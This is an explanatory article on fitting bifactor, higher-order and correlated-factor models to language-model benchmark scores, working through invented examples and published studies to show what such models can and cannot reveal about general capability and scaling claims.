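# Bifactor models of AI capability: a general factor, specific factors, and what they imply for scaling claims

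## Benchmark scores, general factors and scaling claims

A bifactor model is a statistical model that splits test performance into a general factor, which influences every test in a set, and specific factors, each of which influences only one group of tests. Psychologists devised it in the 1930s to study human abilities, and researchers have recently begun to fit it to language models' test scores.

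A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI models. Developers mostly treat a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, so a model with a high score on mathematics problems counts as good at mathematics. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that people really care about whether a system can do mathematics, not about its score on any particular mathematics benchmark. The score is only evidence of that ability, and it is harder to interpret than it seems because scores on quite different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together.

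### The score table

The data form a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. The example below uses invented scores, in percent.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| B | 14 | 4 | 17 | 8 |
| C | 57 | 39 | 60 | 43 |
| D | 69 | 51 | 54 | 37 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 89 | 80 |
| F | 85 | 83 | 70 | 69 |

Model F does well on every test and model B on almost none, so scores in any two columns tend to rise and fall together. Correlation measures this tendency. A correlation of 1 means the scores in two columns rise together in an exact straight-line relation, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. A negative correlation means high scores in one column tend to go with low scores in the other. In this table, algebra and geometry correlate at 0.96, as do history and law. Each mathematics test correlates with each knowledge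 test at about 0.7. All six correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

Correlations don't depend on the average level of the scores. The models score ten points lower on geometry than on algebra on average, but this doesn't affect any of the figures above. If a leaked answer key raised all six models' geometry scores by ten points, every correlation would stay the same.

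The correlations also depend heavily on which models are in the table. Without the two weakest models, A and B, the correlation between algebra and history drops from 0.73 to −0.38. Among the four that remain, those better at algebra tend to be worse at history. A table that runs from very weak models to very strong ones will tend to show a positive manifold, even if the strong models differ considerably in what they do well.

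The rows in real tables are also not always independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, in *AI Cartography*. They point out that many of the entries are further-trained, merged or compressed copies of a small number of base models. These rows therefore provide much less information than 4,000 independent systems would.

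An average across a row can also hide large differences between tests. Model E averages 65 and model D only 53, yet D beats E on both mathematics tests. The same happens with real models. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a broad exam-style benchmark and reported scores by subject for dozens of models. Llama-2-70B, a general-purpose model, scored 37.5% overall, and InternMath-20B-Plus, a mathematics specialist, scored 37.1%. The specialist led by 56.1% to 26.8% in mathematics and trailed by 20.5% to 45.9% in history.

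### Factors, loadings and residuals

A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from the correlations among test scores. In the simplest version, a model's score on a test equals the test's loading times the model's standing on the factor, plus a residual. The loading is how strongly the factor influences the score, and the residual is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain.

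If the scores and the factor each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, two tests that share only the factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. Suppose that a general factor has a loading of 0.84 on all four tests in the invented table. Every pair should then correlate at 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71. This is close to the actual correlations between mathematics and knowledge tests, which are 0.69 and 0.73. But algebra and geometry correlate at 0.96, which is 0.25 higher than predicted. This difference is a residual correlation, meaning a correlation that the fitted factor does not explain. History and law have a residual correlation of the same size.

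The obvious fix is a bifactor model, which adds one specific factor for mathematics and another for knowledge. If two tests were still correlated after the model accounted for these factors, the analyst would have to look for another cause, perhaps questions copied from the same source.

The leftover correlations also bear on whether a narrower ability should count as a separate ability. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). But if MATH correlates just as strongly with a geography quiz, its correlation with FrontierMath isn't evidence of a specifically mathematical skill, because it could equally reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks must also correlate more strongly with each other than with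 benchmarks of other skills (discriminant validity).

### Two ways to condense the table

Researchers use two methods to summarize such a table. People often confuse them because both lead to statements like "one dimension explains most of the variance", where variance means the spread of scores across models.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the table's columns that has the largest possible variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. It summarizes all the variance in the table, including noise and variance specific to each test, and requires no assumption about what produced the scores.

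Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden variables, called factors, produce the variation that the test scores share, and that the rest of each test's variation belongs to an error term specific to that test.

The choice of method matters even in the invented table, where three methods give different results for the same twenty-four numbers. The first principal component accounts for 85% of the variance, a single factor fitted by least squares for 79%, and the general factor with loadings of 0.84, from a model that also includes specific factors, for 71%. The method also matters when interpreting published figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models, based on a factor analysis without specific factors. Kearns also criticizes principal components as measures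 of capability because they make no allowance for measurement error and so follow the particular benchmarks in the table too closely.

Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, every test may load on every factor, and the analyst looks afterwards at which tests cluster together. When there are several factors, the analyst can rotate them into different mixtures that reproduce the correlations equally well, so naming them takes judgement. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher restricts the loadings beforehand, for instance by fixing the loading of history on the mathematics factor at zero, and then checks how well the restricted model reproduces the observed correlations. A poor fit is evidence against the proposed structure.

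### From school marks to the bifactor model

The idea of a general factor began with Spearman's (1904) study of schoolchildren, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Spearman collected pupils' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two pitches apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics with French down to 0.40 for music with pitch. The correlations also followed a regular order, in which classics tended to correlate most strongly with each of the other measures and music or pitch most weakly.

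A single factor produces this kind of order because tests with higher loadings correlate more strongly with every other test. If the loadings are 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music, multiplying them in pairs reproduces all fifteen correlations to within 0.06.

Spearman concluded that different branches of intellectual activity correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". He considered the rest of each ability specific to that branch. After he corrected for measurement error, the common factor made up 99% of classics, 74% of mathematics and 49% of music.

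One case in the same paper does not quite fit. Spearman compared two exercises in Latin with two in French. The Latin exercises correlated with the French ones at 0.59 on average, while the two Latin exercises correlated with each other at 0.66 and the two French ones at 0.71. What the Latin pair had in common therefore correlated with what the French pair had in common at 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71), or 0.86, which means the two shared 74% of their variance. The remaining 26% belonged to Latin alone or to French alone, so it was neither general ability nor specific to a single exercise. Spearman thought that such overlaps appeared only between very similar activities.

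Later psychologists kept finding pairs of tests that correlated more strongly than one general factor could explain. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, credit Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford with the original bifactor model, from 1937, in which every test loads on a general factor and also on a factor for its group. Psychologists usually call the latter a "group factor", while this literature on AI calls it a specific factor. Bifactor analysis is normally confirmatory, as Qiao and colleagues note, because the researcher has to say in advance which tests belong together. With AI models, the items of each benchmark form a ready-made group.

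### Six benchmarks

For AI, the counterpart of the school subjects is a leaderboard's list of benchmarks. The later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard used six.

- MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from law to physics, most of them with ten possible answers.
- GPQA has 448 expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), highly skilled non-experts were right only 34% of the time.
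- BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of difficult artificial tasks, such as keeping track of objects through a series of swaps.
- MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions.
- IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a computer program can check, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word.
- MuSR tests reasoning in several steps over a long story, for example working out the culprit in a murder mystery.

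Hardy and colleagues list the assumptions behind adding up the item scores in each benchmark and averaging the six totals. Each benchmark has to measure roughly one thing, the totals have to be comparable indicators of a smaller set of underlying abilities, and the items have to be uncorrelated once those abilities are held fixed (local independence). If these assumptions fail, two models can reach the same total through different mixtures of general capability, benchmark-specific skill and near-duplicate questions, and nobody can tell the proportions from the total.

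### Three scaling claims

A scaling claim is a claim that capability grows predictably with something. People run three versions together.

One kind of scaling claim concerns parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. People usually mean the number of parameters when they refer to a model's size. Another kind concerns training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used in training. The third concerns release date and is about how much models improve each year. For parameters and compute, researchers usually express the result as a scaling slope, the change in a score or factor for each tenfold increase.

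The neural scaling laws that made such claims famous from 2020 onwards describe error in predicting text, not benchmark scores. Kearns explains that this error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, training data and compute grow in the right ratios. Predicting a GPQA score from that error takes another step. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to it, and one curve may not suit every benchmark.

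The three versions are not equivalent. A developer who trains a small model on far more text raises the compute without changing the parameter count. Size can also be a poor guide to performance when models are trained differently. Wang and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, while Llama-2-70B, which is about eighteen times as large, scored 37.5%. They suggest that the Phi-3 models may owe their results to high-quality training data.

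Release date is the loosest of the three because so much else changes with it. Using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Kearns estimates that training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. A trend in scores over time reflects that growth, but also better training methods, better data and any test questions that were in the training text.

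If a new model beats its predecessor on all six benchmarks, we can't tell from the scores alone which of three explanations is right. One general ability may have improved and raised every score. Many separate abilities may have improved because the developers worked on each of them. Or the scores may have risen for reasons specific to the tests, such as leaked questions or training for the answer format.

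Finding a general factor does not settle a scaling claim either, because correlations between benchmark scores stay the same when every model improves by the same amount. The analyst has to estimate each model's scores on the general and specific factors, then check which of them change with size, compute or date. Even if the general factor rises neatly with size, it may not measure general ability. Language models have a parameter count, which has no human equivalent, and Kearns argues that size affects their scores so strongly that a factor meant to capture general ability can end up as little more than a proxy for size.

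## How the bifactor model works and what its fit can show

Before anyone can check whether the general factor or the specific factors grow with size, compute or date, they need a rule that connects the factors to the scores. In a bifactor model the rule is a sum:

score = general loading × g + specific loading × s + error

Here g and s are an AI model's standings on the general factor and on the specific factor for the test's domain, and the error is the residual. As before, scores and factors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factors and errors are all uncorrelated. Petras (2024), in *Hierarchically structured factor models*, writes the loadings as a table with one row per test and one column per factor. Each row has only two nonzero entries, one for the general factor and one for the test's domain.

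Under the model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their general loadings, plus the product of their specific loadings if the tests belong to the same domain. In matrix notation this is Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ, where Σ holds the predicted covariances between tests, Λ the loadings, Φ the covariances between factors and Θ the error variances. Since the factors are uncorrelated, Φ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

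### Nine tests in three domains

Imagine nine tests, three each of mathematics, coding and instruction following. Every test has a general loading of 0.8 and a specific loading of 0.4. Squaring the loadings gives the shares of variance, so g accounts for 64% of each test, the specific factor for 16%, and error for the remaining 20%. Two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.80. A mathematics test and a coding test correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

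The specific factor for coding measures how much better or worse an AI model codes than other AI models with the same g, not its overall coding ability. An AI model with a g of 2 and a coding factor of −1 should score 1.2 on the coding tests, which is well above average but lower than its g alone would suggest. Petras gives a similar example from personality testing, where a high score on a specific factor for compassion means more compassion than is typical of people who are equally agreeable overall.

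Most benchmark items are simply right or wrong, and a straight-line sum is a poor description of a score that can only be 0 or 1. Item response theory deals with this by modelling the probability of a correct answer. Hardy and colleagues use a version in which the sum above produces a hidden continuous response, and the answer is correct if that response exceeds the item's threshold. Take an item with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, like the nine tests, and a threshold of 0.8. The probability of a correct answer is then

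Φ((0.8g + 0.4s − 0.8) / √0.20)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An AI model that is average on both factors gets this item right about 4% of the time. With a g of 1 the figure is 50%, and with a specific factor of 1 as well it is 81%. The threshold sets the item's difficulty. The loadings, relative to the error, set its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability rises with ability.

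*Identification and Interpretation of the Completely Oblique Rasch Bifactor Model* (Federiakin and Wilson, 2025) uses the Rasch family of item response models, in which every item has the same discrimination. For a right-or-wrong item, the log-odds of a correct answer are then g + s minus the item's difficulty.

### The rival structures

A one-factor model has a general factor but no specific factors, so with equal loadings it predicts the same correlation for every pair of tests. Each of the nine tests correlates at 0.80 with the two others in its domain and at 0.64 with the six outside it, for an average of 0.68. A least-squares fit therefore gives every test a squared loading of 0.68. This leaves residual correlations of +0.12 within domains and −0.04 across them. The single factor also includes some of the domain variance, since the true general factor accounts for only 0.64 of each test's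 variance.

An independent-factor model has one factor per domain, no g, and no correlation between the factors. It reproduces the 0.80 correlation within domains but predicts a correlation of 0 across them. Hardy and colleagues argue that reporting each benchmark on a leaderboard as a separate ability implicitly assumes this structure.

A correlated-factor model also has one factor per domain but lets these factors correlate. In the example, each test has a loading of 0.894 on its domain factor, and the domain factors correlate with each other at 0.80. A higher-order model explains that correlation by making each domain factor depend on g, again with a loading of 0.894, and g influences the tests only through the domain factors. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, warn against comparing domain loadings across these structures. In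 a correlated-factor or higher-order model, the coding factor is coding ability as a whole, whereas in a bifactor model it is what remains of coding ability after accounting for g.

| Structure | What influences a test directly | Predicted correlation within domains | Predicted correlation across domains | Loadings and factor correlations to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | g | 0.68 | 0.68 | 9 |
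| Independent factors | Its domain factor | 0.80 | 0 | 9 |
| Correlated factors | Its domain factor | 0.80 | 0.64 | 12 |
| Higher-order | Its domain factor, which depends on g | 0.80 | 0.64 | 12 |
| Bifactor | g and its specific factor | 0.80 | 0.64 | 18 |

Three of the five structures, including the bifactor one, reproduce the correlations perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the bifactor structure to the other two. A higher-order model and a correlated-factor model can't be told apart with only three domains because, as Petras notes, the higher-order model restricts the correlations between domain factors only when there are at least four factors.

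### How much of a score is general

Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in a total score that comes from the general factor. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the general loadings, squares the sum, and divides by the variance of the total score. For the nine tests, the general factor contributes (9 × 0.8)², or 51.84. The three specific factors add 3 × (3 × 0.4)², or 4.32, and the errors add 9 × 0.20, or 1.80. Omega hierarchical is therefore 51.84 / 57.96, or 0.89.

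This is higher than the 64% for a single test because g accumulates across all nine tests, while the specific factors and errors partly average out. For the same reason, omega hierarchical depends on how many domains the test set covers. With six domains of three tests each and the same loadings, it would be 0.94. A high value means that the total score mostly reflects g, but AI models can still differ considerably in their domain skills.

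The general factor, g, accounts for 74% of the variance in the average of the three mathematics tests. The specific factor for mathematics accounts for about 18%, and error for 8%. Someone who picks an AI model for its high mathematics average is therefore mostly picking it for g.

### Different factors behind the same scores

An AI model with a g of 1 and a mathematics factor of 0 should score 0.8 on each mathematics test, and so should one with a g of 0 and a mathematics factor of 2. The first model will probably score higher on coding tests, because g raises those scores too.

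More tests of the same kind don't always help separate g from the specific factors. Suppose that g goes up by 1 and all three specific factors go down by 2. Each of the nine expected scores then changes by 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0. The tests provide information about only three weighted sums of g and a specific factor, one per domain, but the model has four factors.

Suppose that a new AI model scores 0.8 above average on every test. Its g could be 1 with average specific factors, or its g could be average with all three specific factors at 2. The scores fit both descriptions equally well, so the choice between them depends on the bifactor model's assumptions. If the factors are independent and normally distributed, the first description is far more likely, because it requires only one factor to be one standard deviation above average, while the second requires three factors to be two standard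 deviations above. The ratio of the probability densities is about 245 to 1. The standard method of estimating factor scores therefore gives this AI model 0.89 on g and only 0.15 on each specific factor.

This is reasonable if improvements in different domains are independent. That assumption fails when a developer works on mathematics, coding and instruction following for the same release, but the analysis would still attribute most of the gain to g.

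The ambiguity goes away if the balance between general and specific loadings varies within a domain. Suppose half the items in a mathematics benchmark have loadings of 0.8 on g and 0.2 on the specific factor, and the other half have loadings of 0.5 and 0.6. An AI model with a g of 0.8 and an average specific factor should score 0.64 on the first half and 0.40 on the second. Another with an average g and a specific factor of 1.3 should score 0.26 and 0.78. Both pairs of scores add up to 1.04, so the two models can be told apart only by their item scores.

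Even then, the estimates can be poor. In the nine-test example, the estimated specific factors share only about half their variance with the true ones, compared with 89% for g. Adding unlimited similar tests in the same three domains would raise these figures only to 69% and 92%.

### Linking the factors to something outside the tests

The same trade-off has caused problems in attempts to predict real outcomes. In *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018) analysed the grades of 219 young people (mean age 16) who had taken tests of number series, verbal analogies and figural unfolding (working out which solid a flat sheet folds into). They split each test into two halves and fitted a bifactor model with equal loadings. The model fitted the six half-tests very well, but the estimation failed to converge when they let the factors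 correlate with mathematics and English grades.

Their proof shows why it failed. If every loading is 1, the covariance between a test and a grade is the covariance of g with the grade plus the covariance of the specific factor with the grade. The data determine the sum but not how to divide it between the two.

Eid and colleagues then constrained the model in two ways to get a solution. They first fixed the links between the specific factors and the grades at zero. The model fitted well, and g correlated with mathematics grades at 0.57. Next they fixed the links between g and the grades at zero instead. The model again fitted well, and the three specific factors' correlations with mathematics grades were between 0.45 and 0.57. A researcher who ran only one of these analyses would conclude either that g alone matters for grades or that it doesn't matter at all, depending on which links they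 fixed at zero.

Letting the general loadings differ gave the problem a unique solution, but the standard errors were so large that neither g nor any specific factor correlated significantly with grades. The tests did predict grades, since all three abilities correlated with mathematics grades at between 0.35 and 0.40 in a correlated-factor model of the same data.

The proof also applies when the outside variable is an AI model's size. If the logarithm of the parameter count correlates at 0.5 with each of the nine tests, its correlation with g could be anything from 0.36 to 0.80. Its correlation with every specific factor would be 0.54 if its correlation with g were 0.36, and −0.35 if its correlation with g were 0.80. A claim that only g grows with size, or that only the specific factors do, therefore needs loadings that vary enough within domains to separate g from the specific factors.

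### The proportionality constraint

In a higher-order model, loadings can vary between tests, but the proportionality constraint requires the ratio of general to specific effects to be the same for every test in a domain. Suppose a test has a loading of λ on its domain factor, and the domain factor has a loading of γ on g. The effect of g on the test is λγ, and the effect of the part of the domain factor that g doesn't explain is λ√(1 − γ²). Their ratio is γ/√(1 − γ²), which doesn't depend on λ. Psychologists call the calculation that rewrites a higher-order model in bifactor form the Schmid–Leiman transformation.

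In the nine-test example, the ratio is 2 to 1 throughout, so the higher-order model fits as well as the bifactor model. Whenever the ratio is constant within each domain, a fall in the specific factors can also cancel a rise in g, which is the trade-off described above.

The constraint leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* uses the WAIS-IV, an adult intelligence test, as an example. The higher-order model, rewritten as a bifactor model, has 15 loadings and four ratios, one for each domain. A bifactor model without the constraint would normally have 30 loadings, two for each of the 15 subtests.

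Real tests may well violate the higher-order model's constraint. Suppose the third mathematics test has a general loading of 0.5 and a specific loading of 0.7, perhaps because it consists of specialised proofs. It now correlates at 0.68 with the other mathematics tests and at 0.40 with the coding tests. A higher-order model requires two products of correlations to be equal. The first product is the correlation between the first two mathematics tests times that between the third and a coding test, which is 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.32. The second is the correlation between the first and third mathematics tests times that between the second and the same coding test, which is 0.68 × 0.64, or about 0.44.

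Equalities of this type are called tetrad constraints. *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable* (2017) shows that a higher-order model implies some tetrad constraints that a bifactor model doesn't, and that data can distinguish the two models only to the extent that the data violate those extra constraints.

The choice of model can also change what researchers conclude about the specific abilities. Clark and colleagues had proposed removing g from the domain factors of a higher-order model and treating the remainders like bifactor specific factors. *Issues in Estimating Interpretable Lower Order Factors in Second-Order Hierarchical Models* tested this on simulated data and found that the two sets of factors matched only to the extent that the loadings were proportional. In real data where the loadings were not proportional, the two sets were not always highly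 correlated, and they related differently to outside variables.

### Why a better fit isn't enough

A higher-order model is a bifactor model with extra restrictions, so the bifactor model always fits at least as well before any penalty for complexity. Analysts therefore use fit measures that penalise extra parameters, such as RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom (lower is better). Researchers disagree about whether such penalties are large enough.

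In 2013, Murray and Johnson simulated data from higher-order models with added complications, such as a few tests that depended on two domains or pairs of tests with correlated errors. The bifactor model often fitted these data better than the higher-order model because its additional loadings could absorb the complications. Murray and Johnson concluded that a better fit doesn't show that the bifactor structure is the true one.

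Gignac replied in 2016 that they had not considered the proportionality constraint. In Gignac's simulations, the bifactor model's advantage grew as the data violated the constraint more. On this view, the advantage reflects something real about the loadings. *On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model* (2016) showed that the misfit is not linearly related to the size of the violation, so the gap in fit is a poor guide to how badly the constraint fails. Gignac's reply also does not fully answer the original worry, because an unmodelled link between two items can itself make the loadings look disproportionate.

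A broader criticism concerns fitting propensity, a model's tendency to fit many different patterns of data, including meaningless ones. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables and fitted several structures to them. The structures in each comparison had the same number of free parameters, so any difference in fit had to come from how the parameters were arranged.

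In their clearest result, bifactor models with three specific factors met a lenient threshold of fit on 41.7% of the random matrices, compared with 35.0% for models with four and 29.6% for models with five. Fit was more common with fewer factors because a specific factor can adjust only the pairs of variables inside its own group, and larger groups contain more pairs. Of the 120 pairs that sixteen variables form, three large groups contain 35, while five small ones contain 18. An analyst who sorts benchmarks into a few broad domains will therefore tend to get a better fit than one who uses many narrow domains, even if the broad domains mean nothing.

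They also compared the bifactor model with a two-factor exploratory model, in which any test may load on either factor. The exploratory model was more flexible overall, meeting the threshold for 43.5% of the matrices, against 31.4% for the bifactor model. But 6.8% of the matrices met the threshold only with the bifactor model, which is odd for a model meant to test a theory fixed in advance.

In 2022, however, Bader and Moshagen fitted common model structures to three million random correlation matrices and found that the number of parameters accounted for almost all the differences in flexibility. If so, measures like RMSEA, which adjust for the number of parameters, already allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that the simulations didn't hold the number of parameters constant, included only positive correlations, and excluded cases in which any model failed to converge.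 Excluding those cases removed between a third and more than three quarters of the matrices in one of the two studies.

AI benchmark scores usually correlate positively when the AI models range from weak to strong, so the restriction to positive correlations is less of a flaw than it sounds. Bonifay and colleagues also do not directly compare a standard bifactor model with a higher-order one. Their results are stronger evidence against choosing the number of specific factors by fit than against bifactor models in general.

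Research on mental disorders shows what can go wrong in practice. Bonifay and colleagues describe hundreds of studies of a "p factor", a general tendency to psychological problems. Researchers mostly supported this factor by showing that a bifactor model fitted well. Many took the repeated good fit for successful replication, although the loadings varied markedly from study to study. If a general factor of AI capability is real, its loadings should be reasonably stable across sets of AI models.

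As a more direct check, Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffle items among benchmarks, refit each structure, and compare the fit with that for the true grouping. If a bifactor model fit the shuffled items just as well, its good fit would come from its flexibility.

A better fit may also make little practical difference. Dunn and McCray analysed answers from 17,227 people to 25 grammar and 25 vocabulary questions in an English test. The bifactor model had an RMSEA of 0.046, compared with 0.059 for a single factor, and it also did best on the measures that compare models directly. But the average loading was 0.50 on the general factor and only 0.21 and 0.25 on the specific factors for grammar and vocabulary. In the correlated-factor model, grammar and vocabulary correlated at 0.88, and Dunn and McCray saw little to gain from reporting them separately. The vocabulary questions also came in blocks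 of five that shared a list of possible answers, so the vocabulary factor may partly reflect that format. A specific factor for an AI benchmark could likewise reflect answer format if all the benchmark's items use the same one.

### Weak and vanishing specific factors

Specific factors often turn out weaker than researchers expect. Eid and colleagues point to many published bifactor analyses in which loadings were negative or not significant, and to others in which one of the specific factors wasn't needed to predict outcomes.

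Petras attributes much of this to the tests. Researchers designed many questionnaires with a different structure in mind, so the items were never meant to measure much beyond the general trait. As a rule of thumb, Petras suggests that the squared loadings on a usable specific factor should add up to more than 1. In the nine-test example they add up to 3 × 0.16, or 0.48, so all three specific factors fall well short. Each domain would need seven tests with loadings of the same size to pass. A benchmark with hundreds of items may pass easily if the analyst works with individual items, but a leaderboard with one score per benchmark has far fewer loadings to add up. Adding more AI models wouldn't help either, since Petras found in simulations that estimated scores on weak specific factors stay unreliable however large the sample.

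Some researchers avoid a vanishing factor by using an "S-1" model, in which one domain, the reference, has no specific factor. The general factor then represents whatever the reference domain measures. If mathematics is the reference, the specific factor for coding is the part of coding that isn't shared with mathematics. This makes the factors easier to interpret, but Petras found that it did almost nothing to help with weak factors.

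Switching from the standard bifactor model to an S-1 model, which omits one specific factor, can also change the conclusions completely. An S-1 model with no specific factor for mathematics fits the nine-test correlations perfectly if the specific factors for coding and instruction following may correlate. Mathematics tests then load 0.89 on the general factor, while the other tests load 0.72 on the general factor and 0.54 on their specific factors. The two remaining specific factors correlate at 0.44, whereas the standard model has three specific factors, none of which correlate. Petras proves that any higher-order model can be rewritten in this way, and concludes that a latent variable with positive variance "does not prove the existence of anything in particular".

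### Must the factors be uncorrelated?

Federiakin and Wilson think the standard assumption of uncorrelated factors is often nonsensical. For a mathematics test with algebra and geometry items, a bifactor model requires the general mathematics, algebra and geometry factors all to be uncorrelated with one another. Federiakin and Wilson build on a 2017 argument by Michael Eid and others that the model suits only interchangeable domains, as if someone had drawn them at random from a larger pool. Algebra and geometry don't fit that description, because someone chose them as particular subjects.

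One defence against this objection is that a specific factor is only the part of an ability that remains after accounting for g, so it should be unrelated to g. In the nine-test example, the mathematics and coding factors are uncorrelated, but overall ability in mathematics still correlates with overall ability in coding at 0.80. Federiakin and Wilson acknowledge that other researchers care only about g and use the specific factors to account for similarities between items on the same topic or text. These researchers hardly need the specific factors to make sense on their own. Federiakin and Wilson reply that this approach puts mathematical convenience ahead of describing accurately how the abilities relate.

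The first defence works well for the link between g and the specific factors. It is weaker for the links among the specific factors, because two domains can easily share something that a third lacks. For example, mathematics and coding might both depend on careful symbolic reasoning. If their specific factors in the nine-test example actually correlate at 0.5, mathematics tests correlate with coding tests at 0.72 instead of 0.64. A standard bifactor model can still reproduce every correlation exactly, but only if the general loadings rise to 0.85 for mathematics and coding and fall to 0.75 for instruction following. The general factor then partly reflects symbolic reasoning, and researchers cannot detect this from the fit.

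Federiakin and Wilson propose the completely oblique Rasch bifactor model, in which all the factors may correlate. Normally every item in a Rasch bifactor model depends equally on g and one specific factor, so raising g by 1 and lowering every specific factor by 1 leaves the predicted responses unchanged. Estimating the correlations therefore requires a different test design. They prove that the correlations can be estimated if at least one item depends on g alone and no item belongs to two domains. The other workable design has no item that depends on g alone, but every pair of domains shares at least one item.

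This model fitted simulated data and data from a reading test for first-graders better than earlier versions that allowed only some of the correlations, but its results are harder to interpret. Federiakin and Wilson compare the difficulty to "explaining away", in which evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. If a correct answer could come from g or from a specific factor, a high estimate of one lowers the estimate of the other.

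A typical leaderboard meets neither design condition, because its benchmarks are separate sets of questions and none is known to measure g alone. To estimate all the correlations, analysts would have to add suitable items, such as questions that clearly require both mathematics and coding.

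## Factor analyses of whole-benchmark scores

Leaderboards usually publish one score per AI model per benchmark, so most factor analyses of language models start from a table like the six-model example, only larger. The scores correlate strongly in all of these studies, but the reported number of underlying factors ranges from one to eight.

### Three factors in 29 models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023, including GPT-3 and several of its InstructGPT successors. It used scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. Some tasks were exam-style tests, others involved summarising news articles, and a few measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

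An exploratory factor analysis gave three factors, which the researchers named comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was 0.22, too small to distinguish from zero with 29 models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced largely the same three groups of tasks.

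The three-factor model fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.26 and a CFI of 0.70 (a CFI of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.95). Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample, but their published factor scores suggest a more specific problem, which is that two of the factors depend heavily on a few models. Two closely related InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 on reasoning, in units of roughly one standard deviation, and no other model scored above 1.04. Together they account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.0 and alone accounts for more than half of the variance. With a slightly different set of models, either factor might have looked quite different.

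The study didn't fit a general factor, but its results are compatible with one. Taken at face value, the three correlations between its factors imply a higher-order g on which comprehension loads 1.00, reasoning 0.51 and language modelling 0.43, which would make g identical to the comprehension factor.

### A general factor in 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and test results, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. Their 12 tests came mostly from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The average between human ability tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50.

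They had planned to fit a higher-order model with four domains taken from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and subject knowledge. The model failed because, for two of the domains, the estimated variance left unexplained by g was negative, and a variance cannot be negative.

Their correlation table suggests why. The three reasoning tests had an average correlation of only 0.55 with one another but 0.74 with the subject-knowledge tests, so they hardly formed a domain. One of them, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which the researchers had classed as a reading test, and at 0.45 with the elementary mathematics questions in its own domain. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics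 section, one of which the researchers had put under reasoning and the other under quantitative knowledge. The average model got about 32% on each set, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which may explain part of the low correlation. Categories from human psychology are evidently a poor guide to which AI benchmarks belong together.

Ilić and Gignac then used the data to choose a structure. Models with one or two factors fitted poorly. They chose a bifactor model with a general factor for all 12 tests and one specific factor for reading and subject knowledge. They also allowed residual correlations between three pairs of tests: HellaSwag with Winogrande, European with US history, and two mathematics tests. This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089, which is slightly above the usual limit of 0.08, but the residual correlations were small overall. The general factor accounted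 for 65.6% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. Loadings on the specific factor averaged 0.50.

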